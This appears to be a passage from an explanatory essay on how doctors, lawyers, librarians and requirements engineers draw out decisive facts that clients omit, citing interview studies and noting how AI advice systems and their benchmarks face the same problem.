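# Eliciting facts that users do not know are relevant: lessons from medical, legal and engineering interviews

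## Why people leave out facts that matter

People who ask for advice often leave out a fact that would change the answer, because they do not know it matters. Doctors and lawyers meet this problem every day, and so do requirements engineers, who work out what software must do before anyone builds it. All of them have methods of elicitation, which means getting a person to supply information by asking, showing or prompting. AI systems that give advice now face the same problem, often with much less information than a professional gets in person.

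Suppose a woman's lips swell overnight and she asks what she could have eaten. She doesn't think to mention the blood pressure pill she has taken for four years. If it is an ACE inhibitor, a very common kind, it may well be the cause, because these drugs can make the lips, tongue or throat swell, sometimes after years without trouble. Antihistamines, a usual remedy for allergic swelling, do little against this kind, and if she keeps taking the drug, a later episode may close her airway.

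A man writes that his employer dismissed him last week without giving a reason, and asks what he can do. He does not say where he lives. In most of the United States, an employer can dismiss a worker for almost any reason or none, so he may have no claim. In Germany he may have a good claim, but he generally has only three weeks from receiving the written notice to file it with a labour court. Advice to collect his papers and think things over would do no harm in Ohio, but in Germany it could lead him to miss the deadline and lose the case.

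The owner of an online shop sends a developer a detailed specification of the catalogue, payment and delivery, but leaves out how many people will visit at once. Half of the year's orders arrive on a single weekend in November, and a site built for ordinary traffic will fail that weekend. The owner has been through ten such weekends and takes them for granted, so it doesn't occur to them to write this down. Requirements engineers call this tacit knowledge, which is what a person knows but does not state because it seems obvious or is hard to put into words.

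### What makes a fact decisive

Each of these people left out a decisive fact, a fact about the user's situation that would change the right answer or action. Their requests are underspecified, meaning they lack information needed to determine the right answer. Whether a fact is decisive depends on the question and on what the adviser already knows. The blood pressure pill matters for a question about swollen lips but probably not for one about a splinter.

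Toles, Huang and Yu (2025), in *Learning and Evaluating Factual Clarification Question Generation Without Examples*, give a version of the idea that a program can check. Let x be everything the adviser has so far, f a fact, and R a score for the quality of the resulting answer. The fact counts as supporting if

R(x + f) > R(x − f),

that is, if the answer should score higher with the fact included than with it deleted. The worth of a clarifying question is then R(x + f_r) − R(x), where f_r is the fact that comes back in reply. To put this to work they took trivia questions whose answers rest on several facts, as marked by human annotators, and deleted one of those facts from each. In only 27.6% of the examples could any available reply then improve the answer of the program they tested. Among the possible reasons, another fact might carry the same information, the program might already know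 the missing one, or the annotators might have marked the wrong fact. So a fact can be squarely on topic and still make no difference, given everything else the adviser has. A score can also rise because an answer became fuller while the advice stayed the same, and a fact that does only that is not decisive.

Missing facts are a different problem from ambiguity. Someone who asks for the best route to Portland knows which Portland they mean and can say so when asked. Toles and colleagues separate the two problems because users can generally answer questions about their own intent but may not know the answer to a question of fact. Their example of a user who asks how to clean up a chemical spill is a borderline case. Water can make an alkali metal explode, sweeping can throw a toxic powder into the air, and paper towels may catch fire if they soak up an oxidizer. The phrase "a chemical" is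 arguably ambiguous, but the chemical's identity is a missing fact because the user's purpose is plain and they may not know what was spilled until somebody reads the label.

Preferences concern what a person wants, and that person is the final authority on them. Nobody can look up whether the dismissed man would rather have his job back or a payment. Preferences are harder to separate from facts when a patient refuses blood transfusions on religious grounds. The refusal is a preference, but for a surgeon planning an operation it is much like an allergy, because it rules out options, the patient may not think to mention it before a routine procedure, and finding out late is dangerous. The surgeon has to ask about it just as they would ask about an allergy, although no test or record can overrule the patient's answer about transfusions.

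Some people withhold a fact even though they know, or at least suspect, that it matters. In *Prevalence of and Factors Associated With Patient Nondisclosure of Medically Relevant Information*, Levy, Scherer and colleagues (2018) asked 4,510 US adults in two online samples whether they had ever avoided telling a clinician any of seven kinds of information, including that they took a certain medication. In the younger sample 81.1% had done so, and in the older one 61.4%. The most common reason was not wanting to be judged or lectured, which respondents gave for 81.8% of the withheld items in the younger sample and 64.1% in the older. They also gave "I didn't think it mattered" for 38.6% and 32.9%. The survey asked about *avoiding* disclosure, so respondents had presumably thought about speaking, and they could choose several reasons. Deliberate withholding can therefore overlap with not seeing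 a fact's relevance, as when a patient doesn't mention skipping some of her pills because she is a little ashamed and also supposes it makes no difference. Levy and colleagues add that people may have arrived at their reasons afterwards.

How to elicit a missing fact depends on why the person left it out. Someone who hides a fact out of shame needs a reason to trust the interviewer, and may simply deny it if asked bluntly. If the person does not know the fact is relevant, asking about it may be enough.

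### How a cooperative conversation loses the fact

People often have to know part of the answer already to see that a fact is worth mentioning. Connecting a pill to swollen lips takes some knowledge of pharmacology. A woman who lacks it and thinks swelling comes from food will describe her dinner in detail and leave out the pill.

Studies of herbal remedies and supplements show this sorting, because patients take them on their own and doctors usually learn of them only from the patient. In *Disclosure of complementary medicine use to medical providers*, Foley, Steel and colleagues (2019) pooled 14 studies and estimated that 33% of users tell their medical provider, with a confidence interval from 24% to 43%. In the wider set of 86 papers, some patients said nothing because they feared disapproval, and others because they thought the matter unimportant or their doctor never asked.

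Fear was a minor reason for nondisclosure in two surveys that counted patients' reasons. *Prevalence and Nondisclosure of Complementary and Alternative Medicine Use* (Sanford, Sher and colleagues, 2019) covered 288 Americans with a history of cancer who had not told their physicians that they used complementary or alternative medicine. Among them, 57.4% said one reason was that the physician did not ask, 47.4% that the physician did not need to know, and 3.9% that they were concerned about a negative reaction. *Exploring the Landscape of Complementary and Alternative Medicine (CAM)*, a 2026 survey of multiple sclerosis patients in Riyadh, reports a similar pattern in a smaller sample. Of 64 patients who had not disclosed their use, 33 thought it was not important and 8 feared criticism. Levy and colleagues appear to have found the reverse, but they asked about avoidance, so their question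 covered only deliberate silence. A more serious caution is that the treatments in the cancer survey included massage and meditation, so some of those patients may have been right that their physician did not need to know.

Guzman, Paterniti and colleagues (2019), in *Factors Related to Disclosure and Nondisclosure of Dietary Supplements in Primary Care*, interviewed 78 patients in California within about a week of a visit to a doctor or naturopath. The patients discussed 466 supplements and reported having mentioned 156 of them to the provider, again about a third. Some had not had the subject in mind; one explained, "It's more just not really thinking about it." Another saw no reason to mention a supplement that seemed very safe. Patients most often disclosed a supplement because the provider asked, and next most often because a related topic came up. For example, a patient whose doctor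 asked about sleep thought at once of melatonin. The reasons patients gave did not vary with the type of supplement, and patients did not seem to distinguish herbal products that can interact with prescription drugs from products that need no discussion.

Listeners make the loss worse by drawing conclusions from what a speaker leaves out. In 1975 the philosopher Paul Grice described conversation as a cooperative activity with unwritten rules, which he called maxims. A University of Washington handout words his maxim of quantity as "Be informative" and "Do not be more informative than is required." According to the University of Edinburgh's teaching page *Implicature*, listeners draw conclusions from omissions because they can expect speakers to be just as informative as the conversation requires. In an example from eCampusOntario's *Pragmatics*, Aya asks whether Raj fed the cat and cleaned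 the litterbox. Bo replies that Raj fed the cat, and Aya infers that Raj did not clean the litterbox.

Aya's inference works because her question named the litterbox and Bo knew she wanted to hear about it. The woman with the swollen lips follows the maxim just as well as Bo does, reporting what seems required and leaving out the rest. A listener who takes her silence about medication to mean she has nothing to report is assuming she knew that medication was required. She didn't know, so the listener misses the fact even though both of them cooperated.

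A direct question makes an omission more informative. Once a doctor has asked about regular medication, a patient who takes a daily pill would normally mention it, so a "no" is evidence that the patient takes none. That evidence is fallible, because people forget things and may not think of a daily pill as medication.

### Where the idea comes from

Library science had a detailed account of the problem by the 1960s. In 1968 Robert Taylor, in *Question-Negotiation and Information Seeking in Libraries*, drew on taped interviews with reference librarians and information specialists, most of whom served engineers and scientists. Taylor distinguished four levels of need:

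- the visceral need, a vague dissatisfaction that the person probably cannot put into words;
- the conscious need, a rambling mental description of the area of doubt;
- the formalized need, a clear statement of the question;
- the compromised need, the question recast to fit what the person thinks the library's files can deliver.

The librarian hears the compromised version of the question and has to work back from it. One client asked for a directory address but needed a search on molds. Another asked for a copy of *Aviation Week* but was working on a broad company proposal on commercial aviation. A third wanted to verify that a place existed, and the inquiry became a search for information on rat repellents. These people left out their purpose because they assumed a library needs a title or a place name, not because they had forgotten it or wanted to hide it.

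Taylor found that librarians collect five kinds of information when they interview someone about a request: the subject, the purpose, the person's background, how the request fits the way the files are organized, and what sort of answer the person will accept. Purpose was "probably the most critical", because people who cannot define what they want can often still explain why they want it. One librarian compared the interview to chess, and Taylor remarked that only the librarian knows the rules. These findings come from practitioners' own accounts. Taylor did not count how often an opening question misleads, and said that no quantitative data on the process existed.

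In *ASK for Information Retrieval*, Belkin, Oddy and Brooks (1982) applied this idea to computer search, describing their starting point as a restatement, perhaps an extension, of Taylor's ideas. Search systems of the time looked for the document that most closely matched the request. That works only if users can specify what they need, and Belkin and colleagues argued that they mostly cannot, because they lack the knowledge they came to the system to find. Matching compares a document, which states what its author knows, with a request that arises from what the user does not know. They named this condition of the user an anomalous state of knowledge, the ASK of the title, and proposed that a system should collect a description of the user's problem and work out the need from it. In their design study, plain matching seemed right for the needs of only two of 35 subjects.

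A person in an anomalous state of knowledge has noticed a gap in what they know but cannot say what would fill it. The people in the opening cases have such a gap too, but they already know a fact that would help to fill it. The woman with the swollen lips, for example, knows that she takes the pill. She does not connect it with her swollen lips, so even a full and honest description of her problem may leave the pill out.

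### Law students writing from memory

If people need expert knowledge to recognize which facts are relevant, those with more of that knowledge should leave out fewer relevant facts. *LexPilot* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports a small study of this question. The researchers hired 16 undergraduates, eight studying law and eight with no legal background, and chose 50 Chinese civil judgments, each of which depended on two points of dispute. For each case, a student had two minutes to read the plaintiff's claims and the facts, then wrote from memory to a legal assistant, as the plaintiff, describing the case in detail and asking whether the claims would succeed. Every student did this for all 50 cases, producing 800 texts in total. Two experts with master's degrees in law had marked the key detail behind each point of dispute, and they checked which of these details each text included.

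| | No legal background | Law majors |
|---|---|---|
| Share of key details covered | 68.1% | 86.6% |
| Texts with both key details | 224 of 400 | 317 of 400 |
| Texts with one | 97 | 59 |
| Texts with neither | 79 | 24 |
| Average length in tokens (words or pieces of words) | 157.6 | 174.2 |

44% of the laypeople's texts lacked at least one detail on which the outcome depended, compared with 21% of the law majors'. The modest difference in length seems unlikely to explain much of this gap. In one incomplete text, a farmer says he took a neighbour's sheep after it ate his crops. The police mediated, and the two signed a document. Days later the neighbour carried off 500 bundles of his cornstalks, and he asks whether he can sue for their value. He mentions the document, but not whether it gave her the cornstalks.

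The 800 texts come from only sixteen students, eight in each group, so one careless or gifted student could noticeably change a group's result. The two groups may also differ in more than legal training. The task tests memory as well as judgement, and a law student may recall the decisive clause because it fits a pattern learned in class rather than because they know an adviser needs it. Real plaintiffs have lived through their cases and will not forget them in two minutes. But they must pick the relevant facts out of months of grievance without a court-written summary, so they could leave out key facts more often than the students did. The result is what one would expect if expertise helps people know what to mention, although the law majors still missed about one key detail in seven. It does not give an omission rate for actual clients.

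### Language models and how researchers test them

Most AI systems that people ask for advice are language models, which are programs trained on a very large body of text to predict the next token. They produce a reply by making that prediction repeatedly. Immediately after this training, a model only continues text, so it might follow a medical question with three more, as an exam paper would.

Developers turn such a model into an assistant by training it further. In preference training, people, or models standing in for them, compare replies to the same message and choose the better one, and the developer adjusts the model to make replies of the preferred kind more likely. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts a task, a scoring rule or another program gives the attempt a number called the reward, and the developer adjusts the model to make high-scoring behaviour more frequent. Preference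 training often uses reinforcement learning, with rewards derived from the comparisons. Whether either method trains the model to ask about missing facts depends on whether replies that ask are preferred or score higher.

Users often give chatbots little information to start with. *What's Up, Doc?* (Paruchuri, Aziz et al., 2025) presents a dataset of about 11,000 real health conversations with chatbots, in which the average user message was 24 tokens long and 55% of the conversations had a single turn. Some short messages, such as "What is a vasectomy?", need no follow-up. But some users asked for a recommendation and only later supplied the detail that ruled it out. One asked how to reduce a lab value, and later mentioned that a clinician had called it genetic and not something to act on. That detail would not have come up if the conversation had ended after one turn.

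Researchers compare systems using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a rule for scoring the results. A benchmark for elicitation needs someone who holds a hidden fact, and paying people to play that part in thousands of conversations is expensive. The usual substitute is a simulated user, a program (usually a language model) that plays a person holding facts the tested system must discover. Zhang and colleagues built their LexPilot benchmark along these lines from 432 court judgments. A simulated user typically has the decisive fact in its instructions and gives it when asked a suitable question. But the woman with the swollen lips may answer the same question with "no, nothing", because after four years of taking the pill with breakfast she no longer thinks about it. Researchers need trials with members of the public, such as the Oxford trial of medical chatbots, to catch answers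 like hers.

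## How doctors take a history

Medical students learn to take a history, an interview that covers the same topics in much the same order for almost every patient. Current medicines are one of the topics, so a doctor who sees the woman with the swollen lips does not have to wait for her to mention the blood pressure pill. The history is medicine's version of the intake interview, the first structured conversation in which a professional gathers the facts of a case.

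### From the open invitation to the summary

The doctor starts with an open question, such as "What brings you in today?", and lets the patient talk, so the patient can raise concerns that the doctor had no reason to ask about. The woman describes her lips and, because nobody interrupts her, goes on to mention a dry cough that has bothered her for months. She thinks the cough is unrelated, but ACE inhibitors commonly cause one.

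The doctor then takes the history of the present complaint, asking when the trouble began, how it has changed, what makes it better or worse and what other symptoms came with it. Patients usually know these details but leave them out because they seem minor. The woman's lips swelled over several hours and never itched. Something similar had happened in the spring, but she didn't think to mention it because it went away by itself.

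Questions about past illness, operations and hospital stays bring out conditions that the patient considers finished or under control. The woman calls herself healthy, and her blood pressure is normal while she takes the pill. She would answer yes to both "Are you otherwise well?" and "Has a doctor ever told you that you have high blood pressure?", but only the second answer would lead the doctor to the pill.

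Next the doctor asks directly about medicines, including those bought without a prescription, to find treatments that patients have stopped noticing or do not count as medicine, such as a contraceptive, eye drops or a herbal tea. *Perceptions about complementary therapies* (Eisenberg, Kessler and Van Rompay, 2001) reports a national telephone survey of American adults. Among 831 who had used a complementary therapy and seen a medical doctor in the past year, between 63% and 72% had not told the doctor about at least one type of therapy. The most common reasons were "It wasn't important for the doctor to know" (61%) and "The doctor never asked" (60%). Only 14% thought the doctor would disapprove, though 31% said it was none of the doctor's business. A routine question addresses both common reasons, because the patient no longer has to judge what the doctor needs to know. It does less to stop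 patients hiding a medicine on purpose. In the survey by Levy and colleagues, 15.5% of the younger sample and 10.4% of the older one had at some time deliberately not mentioned a medication they took.

Doctors ask about allergies mainly because they may prescribe a drug later in the visit. A patient with an earache has no reason to bring up the rash that penicillin gave them at age six, and may not know that the doctor is about to prescribe a related drug.

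Family history covers illnesses that run in families. The woman is unlikely to connect her swollen lips with a grandfather who died suddenly of a swollen throat, but a rare inherited disorder can cause both. Social history covers work, home, smoking, alcohol, other drugs and travel, which patients tend not to think of as medical. A baker whose wheeze clears up every weekend may have noticed the pattern without realizing that flour dust could explain it.

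In the review of systems, the doctor goes through the body one system at a time, asking about symptoms such as headaches, breathlessness, changes in bowel habit and painful joints. These questions are meant to uncover symptoms that the patient puts down to age or stress, and signs of a second illness unrelated to the reason for the visit.

At the end of the interview, the doctor summarizes the story and asks the patient to correct any misunderstandings. A wrong statement may also remind the patient of a fact that the questions did not bring up. For example, a patient who hears "So you don't take anything regularly" may reply, "Well, only my blood pressure tablet."

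### Screening questions and hypothesis-driven questions

Much of this sequence consists of screening questions, which a doctor asks everyone with a given kind of problem, whatever they have said so far. Along the way, the doctor asks hypothesis-driven questions, chosen because their answers would distinguish between the explanations under consideration. Primary Care Notebook's *History-taking (relative importance)* gives the example of thyrotoxicosis, an excess of thyroid hormone. A dislike of hot weather and weight loss with an increased appetite are good evidence for distinguishing it from other conditions. Tiredness and irritability are also symptoms, but they are less useful because so many other conditions cause them.

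A patient's "no" can be as useful as a "yes". Doctors use the term "pertinent negative" for the absence of something they would expect if a particular explanation were right. An allergic reaction to food often causes itching or hives, so their absence in the woman with the swollen lips makes an allergy less likely and should lead the doctor to consider her medicines.

Figures for fainting show how much a negative answer can do. According to *Effect of Supervised Students' Involvement on Diagnostic Accuracy in Hospitalized Medical Patients*, Alboni and colleagues studied 341 patients who had fainted. A history of heart disease had a sensitivity of 95% for a cardiac cause, meaning that 95% of patients with a cardiac cause had such a history. Its specificity was 45%, meaning that 45% of the patients with other causes had no such history. From these two figures one can work out a likelihood ratio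 for each answer, which is the number by which the answer multiplies the odds of a cardiac cause:

"yes": 0.95 / (1 − 0.45) ≈ 1.7

"no": (1 − 0.95) / 0.45 ≈ 0.11

Suppose that one fainting patient in five has a cardiac cause. A "yes" to a question about heart disease raises the probability of a cardiac cause from 20% to about 30%, and a "no" lowers it to under 3%. These figures hold only if somebody asked and the patient answered correctly. A patient who never mentioned heart disease has not given a "no", which is why doctors write pertinent negatives in their notes.

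A red flag is a symptom or circumstance that points to a dangerous condition needing urgent action. For swollen lips, red flags include a swollen tongue, a changed voice and trouble swallowing or breathing. A person with back pain is unlikely to mention difficulty urinating, because the bladder seems unrelated to the back. Together the two symptoms can mean that something is pressing on the nerves at the base of the spine, and the patient may need an operation within hours to avoid permanent damage, including incontinence. Doctors therefore ask everyone with back pain whether they have trouble urinating. Nearly all will say no, but asking takes only a few seconds. Because everyone with back pain is asked, this is a screening question, although it was chosen to detect one particular condition.

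Hypothesis-driven questions save time, but their value depends on the doctor's list of explanations, which forms early. *The contribution of different components of the clinical encounter* concluded that doctors often reached accurate hypotheses on very limited information. Physical examination and urgent laboratory tests added few correct hypotheses and were more useful for eliminating alternatives. The danger is premature closure, which means settling on an answer before asking enough questions. A doctor who decides within a minute that the woman has a food allergy may ask sensible questions about nuts, shellfish and restaurants, but none of them will lead to the pill. The routine question about medicines will reveal it, because doctors ask that question whatever they suspect.

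### How often the history gives the diagnosis

Medical teachers often say that a careful history leads to the diagnosis 80% of the time. *A is for aphorism* traces the saying to a British study, *Relative Contributions of History-taking, Physical Examination, and Laboratory Investigation to Diagnosis* (Hampton, Harrison and colleagues, 1975). Physicians in general medical clinics filled in a form at set points for each new patient, recording the diagnosis in the family doctor's referral letter, then their own diagnosis after taking the history, and again after the physical examination. Two months later the researchers compared these with the diagnosis in the patient's records.

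In 66 of 80 patients, the diagnosis based on the letter and the history matched the clinic's final diagnosis. Physical examination helped with the diagnosis in seven patients and laboratory investigations in another seven, though only four of those seven had a positive laboratory finding. The physicians were somewhat worse at predicting what would happen to the patient, such as admission or a return to the family doctor, and were right after the history in 60 of the 80 cases.

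The saying leaves out the family doctor's letter. In 37 patients, the final diagnosis was the one the family doctor had already made, or neither the family doctor nor the clinic could make a firm diagnosis. The clinic physician's own history changed the diagnosis in 34. The family doctor's diagnosis must often have rested on an earlier history, so this is still good evidence for talking to patients, but the clinic physicians already had information from the letter. The first impression could also influence the final diagnosis. If a physician diagnosed anxiety after taking the history and nothing later contradicted it, the study counted the history as correct.

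Hampton and colleagues excluded 40 patients referred for high blood pressure, because a measurement had already established the diagnosis, and warned against applying the result beyond non-urgent referrals. Roshan and Rao (2000), in *A study on relative contributions of the history, physical examination and investigations*, followed 100 patients in India with new or undiagnosed conditions and found a similar proportion, with the history leading to the diagnosis in 77 of the 98 patients who eventually received one. Confidence in the correct diagnosis averaged 6.36 out of 10 after the history, 7.57 after the examination and 9.84 after the tests, so the examination and tests helped even when the history had already pointed to the right diagnosis. Breda, Yousif and colleagues (2026), in *SymptomAI*, a trial of a symptom-checking chatbot, cite these two studies and a 1992 study by Peterson and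 colleagues for an estimate that the history leads to the diagnosis in 75 to 80% of cases.

The share can be much lower for some complaints. *Effect of Supervised Students' Involvement* also describes a study by Leuppi and colleagues of 243 patients with chest symptoms, in which the diagnosis after the history was correct for 41% of patients. Many chest conditions feel alike to the patient, and questioning cannot distinguish two diseases if patients give the same answers for both.

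These percentages don't measure how complete the histories were. *Clinician-Grounded Quality Assurance for AI-Assisted Psychiatric Intake* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites 1987 work by Roter and Hall that did. It used standardized patients, who are people trained to play a patient with a fixed set of facts, so the researchers knew what there was to find. Physicians elicited only about 55% of the information that experts judged important. Disclosure correlated more strongly with open-ended questions (0.72) than with closed ones (0.37). However, standardized patients follow instructions about what to reveal, and those instructions may favour open questions more than a real patient's habits would.

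### Interruptions and the wording of a question

The open invitation fails if the doctor does not leave time for an answer. In 1984 Beckman and Frankel reported on 74 visits to an inner-city practice, most of them with doctors still in training. Patients finished their opening statement in 23% of the visits. In 52 visits the doctor redirected the patient, after an average of 18 seconds, and only one of those patients later finished describing their concerns.

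Marvel, Epstein and colleagues (1999), in *Soliciting the Patient's Agenda*, checked whether experienced doctors did better. In recordings of 264 visits to 29 family physicians in the United States and Canada, patients finished listing their concerns in 28% of visits. Doctors who redirected a patient did so after an average of 23.1 seconds, usually after hearing a single concern and most often by asking a closed question about it. Patients who finished without being redirected took only about six seconds longer. The coding was strict, and even "Tell me more about the leg pain" counted as a redirection, although some of the physicians who said it then went back and asked for other concerns.

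Patients raised a new concern unprompted after the history was over in 34.9% of visits in which the doctor had never asked for concerns, and in 14.9% of visits in which the doctor had. Patients who were allowed to finish their statements expressed only slightly more concerns than those who were not (an average of 1.30 versus 1.17), and the difference could easily be due to chance. Asking repeatedly seems to have mattered more, since patients expressed more concerns in visits where the doctor did so. But this is only a correlation, and doctors may well keep asking because patients keep raising concerns.

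A newer and more widely quoted figure, 11 seconds, comes from *Eliciting the Patient's Agenda*, in which Singh Ospina, Phillips and colleagues analysed 112 recorded visits. Clinicians invited the patient's concerns in 40 visits and interrupted in 27 of those, after a median of 11 seconds. Patients who were not interrupted finished in a median of six seconds. The two medians are compatible because they describe different patients, and people with little to say finish before anyone can interrupt them. Mohammed and Yeung (2019) had called the result self-contradictory in a letter to the journal, arguing that if patients need six seconds, at least half should have finished before an interruption at 11. Singh Ospina and colleagues suggest that many of the completed statements came from patients who said they had no concerns, and they cite earlier studies in which patients left to speak freely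 took an average of 92 seconds.

The recordings came from trials of tools that help patients choose a treatment for a known condition, such as osteoporosis or diabetes. In many of these visits, the patient and clinician probably knew the topic beforehand, which may be one reason so few clinicians asked. The 36% figure is not a reliable estimate of the rate in ordinary appointments.

Some doctors ask whether there is anything else, and one experiment suggested that the exact words matter a great deal. Heritage and colleagues (2007), in *Reducing patients' unmet concerns in primary care*, worked with 20 American family physicians and 224 patients who had come about an acute problem. Patients listed their concerns before the visit. After four ordinary visits, each physician received one of two questions at random, to ask once the patient had presented the main concern:

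- "Is there *anything* else you want to address in the visit today?"
- "Is there *something* else you want to address in the visit today?"

The reasoning, which came from linguistics, was that English speakers use "any" mostly in negative sentences, such as "I don't have any pain", so the word may lead a listener towards "no". Compared with the ordinary visits, the "something" version eliminated 78% of unmet concerns, which were those that patients had listed but the visit did not address. The researchers could not distinguish the effect of the "anything" version from that of asking nothing. Neither question made the visits longer.

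A British study did not find the same difference. In *Findings from a feasibility study to improve GP elicitation of patient concerns*, Leydon, Stuart and colleagues recruited 320 patients and assigned 21 general practitioners to ask about "any other concerns", ask about "some other concerns" or carry on as usual. The wording did not seem to affect how many concerns patients raised. There was little room for improvement, since only nine of the 252 patients with complete data left without raising everything they had planned. In about half of the visits without a scripted question, patients raised a further concern unprompted. The study was also a trial run, too small to detect a modest effect, and "Are there some other concerns?" sounds less natural than the American version. Leydon and colleagues suggest that asking early may matter more than the choice of word. Doctors who ask late, as many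 do, may have no time left to deal with the answer.

Writers on the medical interview disagree about how far a doctor should push. Some advise asking until the patient has nothing left to add. *Agenda-setting in the clinical encounter* argues that this is not practical in a short visit.

All of these studies count concerns, which patients already know they have. Heritage and colleagues also counted concerns that came up in the visit but were not on the patient's list, and neither wording changed how many of these there were. "Something else" therefore seems to help patients say what they had planned to say. The woman with the swollen lips could speak without interruption, answer "something else?" truthfully and still not mention her pill, because she has no concern about it. The doctor needs to ask about medicines to find out that she takes it.

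### Whether to ask about every body system

A routine question can find a fact that the patient would never have raised, which is a reason to ask many of them. The full review of systems comes close to asking as many as possible, and doctors have argued about it for decades. Hoffbrand's *Away with the system review*, subtitled "a plea for parsimony", argues against the textbook advice to ask every patient specific questions about each system, which could mean as many as 60 questions.

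Asking sixty questions takes time and produces false alarms, because most people have a headache, a sore knee or a bad night now and then. Suppose each question has a 2% chance of getting a meaningless "yes". If the answers are independent, the chance of at least one such "yes" is 1 − 0.98⁶⁰, or about 70%. The doctor then has to follow it up, and may order tests that produce more false alarms.

Verdon and Siemens (1997), in *Yield of Review of Systems in a Self-administered Questionnaire*, measured how often a review of systems, a checklist of symptoms across the body, finds undetected disease. They took questionnaires from 248 patients in a university family practice and checked in the medical records whether positive answers had led to a new diagnosis and some treatment. The yield of the whole review was 10.5%, which they considered very acceptable compared with other ways of looking for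 undetected disease. Individual questions yielded between 0 and 1.6%. Only 3.3% of "yes" answers led to a new diagnosis, so a doctor would have to look into about 30 of them to make one.

In *Yield of the screening review of systems* (1992), doctors questioned 550 patients admitted to a university hospital about symptoms of the heart, lungs and digestive system. They made 26 new diagnoses in 25 patients (about 5%) and judged that two of these patients may have gained years of life. They estimated that the questioning compared favourably in cost-effectiveness with other accepted screening.

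The review of systems, in which the doctor asks about each part of the body in turn, is most useful for finding diseases that nobody suspects. A man who comes in about a cough may mention, when the doctor asks about his bowels, that he has noticed blood for some months and put it down to haemorrhoids. Even a skilled doctor would have missed this by asking only questions that tested possible explanations for the cough, because none of them would have led to his bowels.

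Neither study compared its patients with similar patients who had no review, so doctors might have made some of the diagnoses anyway. A new diagnosis also does not necessarily benefit the patient. Still, the results fit both sides of the argument, because the review as a whole does lead to diagnoses but many of its questions lead to almost none. This suggests keeping the productive questions and dropping the rest. A question about medicines is more worth including than most questions about symptoms, because nearly any answer can affect what the doctor prescribes.

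*Assessment of junior doctors' admission notes* examined 860 notes and found that 79.7% contained a complete review of systems, but 92.8% had nothing about medications and 96.3% had nothing about family history. Some doctors may have asked about these without writing down the answers, and a hospital may record medicines on a separate chart. A written review of systems also doesn't prove that the doctor asked about every system, since one line can record all the remaining systems as negative.

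### Computers that took histories

A computer can ask all 60 questions without using the doctor's time, and it never skips one because the clinic is running late. In 1966 Warner Slack and colleagues at the University of Wisconsin described a program that questioned patients directly and chose later questions based on earlier answers. Other programs followed, many for a single specialty. *Digital Tools Designed to Obtain the History of Present Illness From Patients*, a review of such programs, describes one that Australian researchers evaluated in 1997. Patients admitted to a psychiatric hospital privately answered yes-or-no questions about their symptoms, and the program produced a list of possible diagnoses.

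The same review reports a 2002 study of ParentLink, a program that let parents type the reason for their child's visit in their own words. Parents wrote between 1 and 142 words, and seven of 30 entries contained details or observations that the physicians had not documented. A physician may have heard a detail and left it out as unimportant, and the comparison does not show that the missing details would have changed any child's treatment. The parents supplied these details in an open text box, much as they might respond to a doctor's open invitation to talk, rather than in answer to a long list of screening questions.

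## How lawyers interview new clients

Lawyers ask every new client a few standard questions, listen to the client's story, and work out the remaining questions from the legal rules that might apply. They can't write a standard list as complete as a doctor's, because the facts that matter depend on which rule applies, and most clients don't know the rules. Doctors can ask every patient much the same questions, since anyone may be taking a medicine or have an allergy.

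The best-known method for interviewing new clients comes from *Legal Interviewing and Counseling*, a 1977 textbook by David Binder and Susan Price. According to *Client-Centered Counseling* (Dinerstein, 1990), lawyers had traditionally asked whatever they needed to fit a problem into a legal category, then recommended a course of action to a mostly passive client. Binder and Price wanted the client to make the decisions. Ninety-four law schools had adopted their book by 1987.

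### From the client's story to the lawyer's theories

The lawyer first identifies the problem by asking what has happened and what the client wants, and leaves the details for later. A client might answer that his employer dismissed him last week and that he wants his job back.

Next the lawyer asks for the whole story in order, saying little more than "What happened next?" *A Three-Step Approach to Effective Client/Witness Interviews* (Maerowitz, 1997) explains why the lawyer should also ask about the time before and after the client's story. In one teaching case, an elderly woman cut her niece out of her will a few days before she died. The niece always began her account with her aunt moving in with her, so she left out that her aunt had befriended a neighbour years earlier. That neighbour became a beneficiary of the new will. Because the niece usually ended with her aunt's death, she also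 missed a conversation at the funeral about the aunt's mental capacity.

Maerowitz, who learned the method from Binder, then goes back over the timeline and asks whether anything happened between each event and the next. A client who was fired from his job may remember security guards clearing his office and the company president calling him in. When the lawyer asks about the time in between, the client may recall colleagues who came by and commented. Those colleagues could be witnesses. The Law Society of British Columbia's *Interviewing Guide*, a marking sheet for interviews, tells lawyers to interrupt the client's account only to clarify a point, keep the client on track or avoid a gap in the chronology.

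The lawyer tests legal theories, the grounds on which the client might win, only after hearing the client's story. Binder's later textbook recommends a pattern of questions called the T-funnel. On each topic, the lawyer starts with open questions (the top of the T), which bring out facts that the lawyer had not thought of. When the client has nothing to add, the lawyer asks narrow questions (the stem) about points the client did not mention, to bring out facts that the client had not thought of.

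Some teachers who broadly agree with the funnel still criticize it. CALI's *Probing for Details and Confirming Information in The Middle of the Interview*, a chapter in an online textbook for law students, describes a cycle instead, so that lawyers remember to return to open questions after narrow ones. It also warns against letting legal theories limit the questions, because an unexpected fact may point to a theory the lawyer has not considered.

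Little research supports this advice. Smith (2008), in *Was It Good for You Too?*, observed that much of what law schools teach about interviewing rests on theory alone. The paper compares in detail how two experienced lawyers each interviewed an actor playing the representative of a small business in a dispute with a former employee. The actors knew the facts of a real closed case and improvised their answers. Neither lawyer specialized in the relevant law.

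Attorney A let his client tell the story and then asked follow-up questions. Attorney B started questioning almost at once, guided by his legal theories.

| | Attorney A | Attorney B |
|---|---|---|
| Length of interview | 29 minutes | 36 minutes |
| Questions asked | 56 | 109 |
| Times the lawyer interrupted | 4 | 46 |
| Client's comfort with the lawyer, out of 10 | 8 | 9 |
| Client's confidence in the lawyer, out of 10 | 7 | 9 |

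Attorney B never learned that his client wanted to sue for the return of wages the company had paid. He also missed a large increase in the price of the product, which might have explained the former employee's poor sales. He learned almost nothing that Attorney A had not also learned, and Smith judged that most of his theories would prove legally irrelevant. Yet his client gave him higher ratings than Attorney A received, perhaps because his many pointed questions made him seem knowledgeable.

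The comparison covers only two interviews, with different actors, so some of the contrast may come from the actors. A specialist would also ask better-aimed early questions than Attorney B did. Most of Attorney A's questions were yes-or-no, but his client often volunteered more than they required. When he asked whether there was a written agreement, for example, the client added that he had drafted it himself from a standard form. Smith concluded that giving the client time to talk mattered more than how the lawyer phrased the questions.

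### How a legal rule generates questions

A legal claim has elements, which are the things a person must show to win. If any element is missing, the claim fails, so the lawyer can use the elements as a list of facts to ask about.

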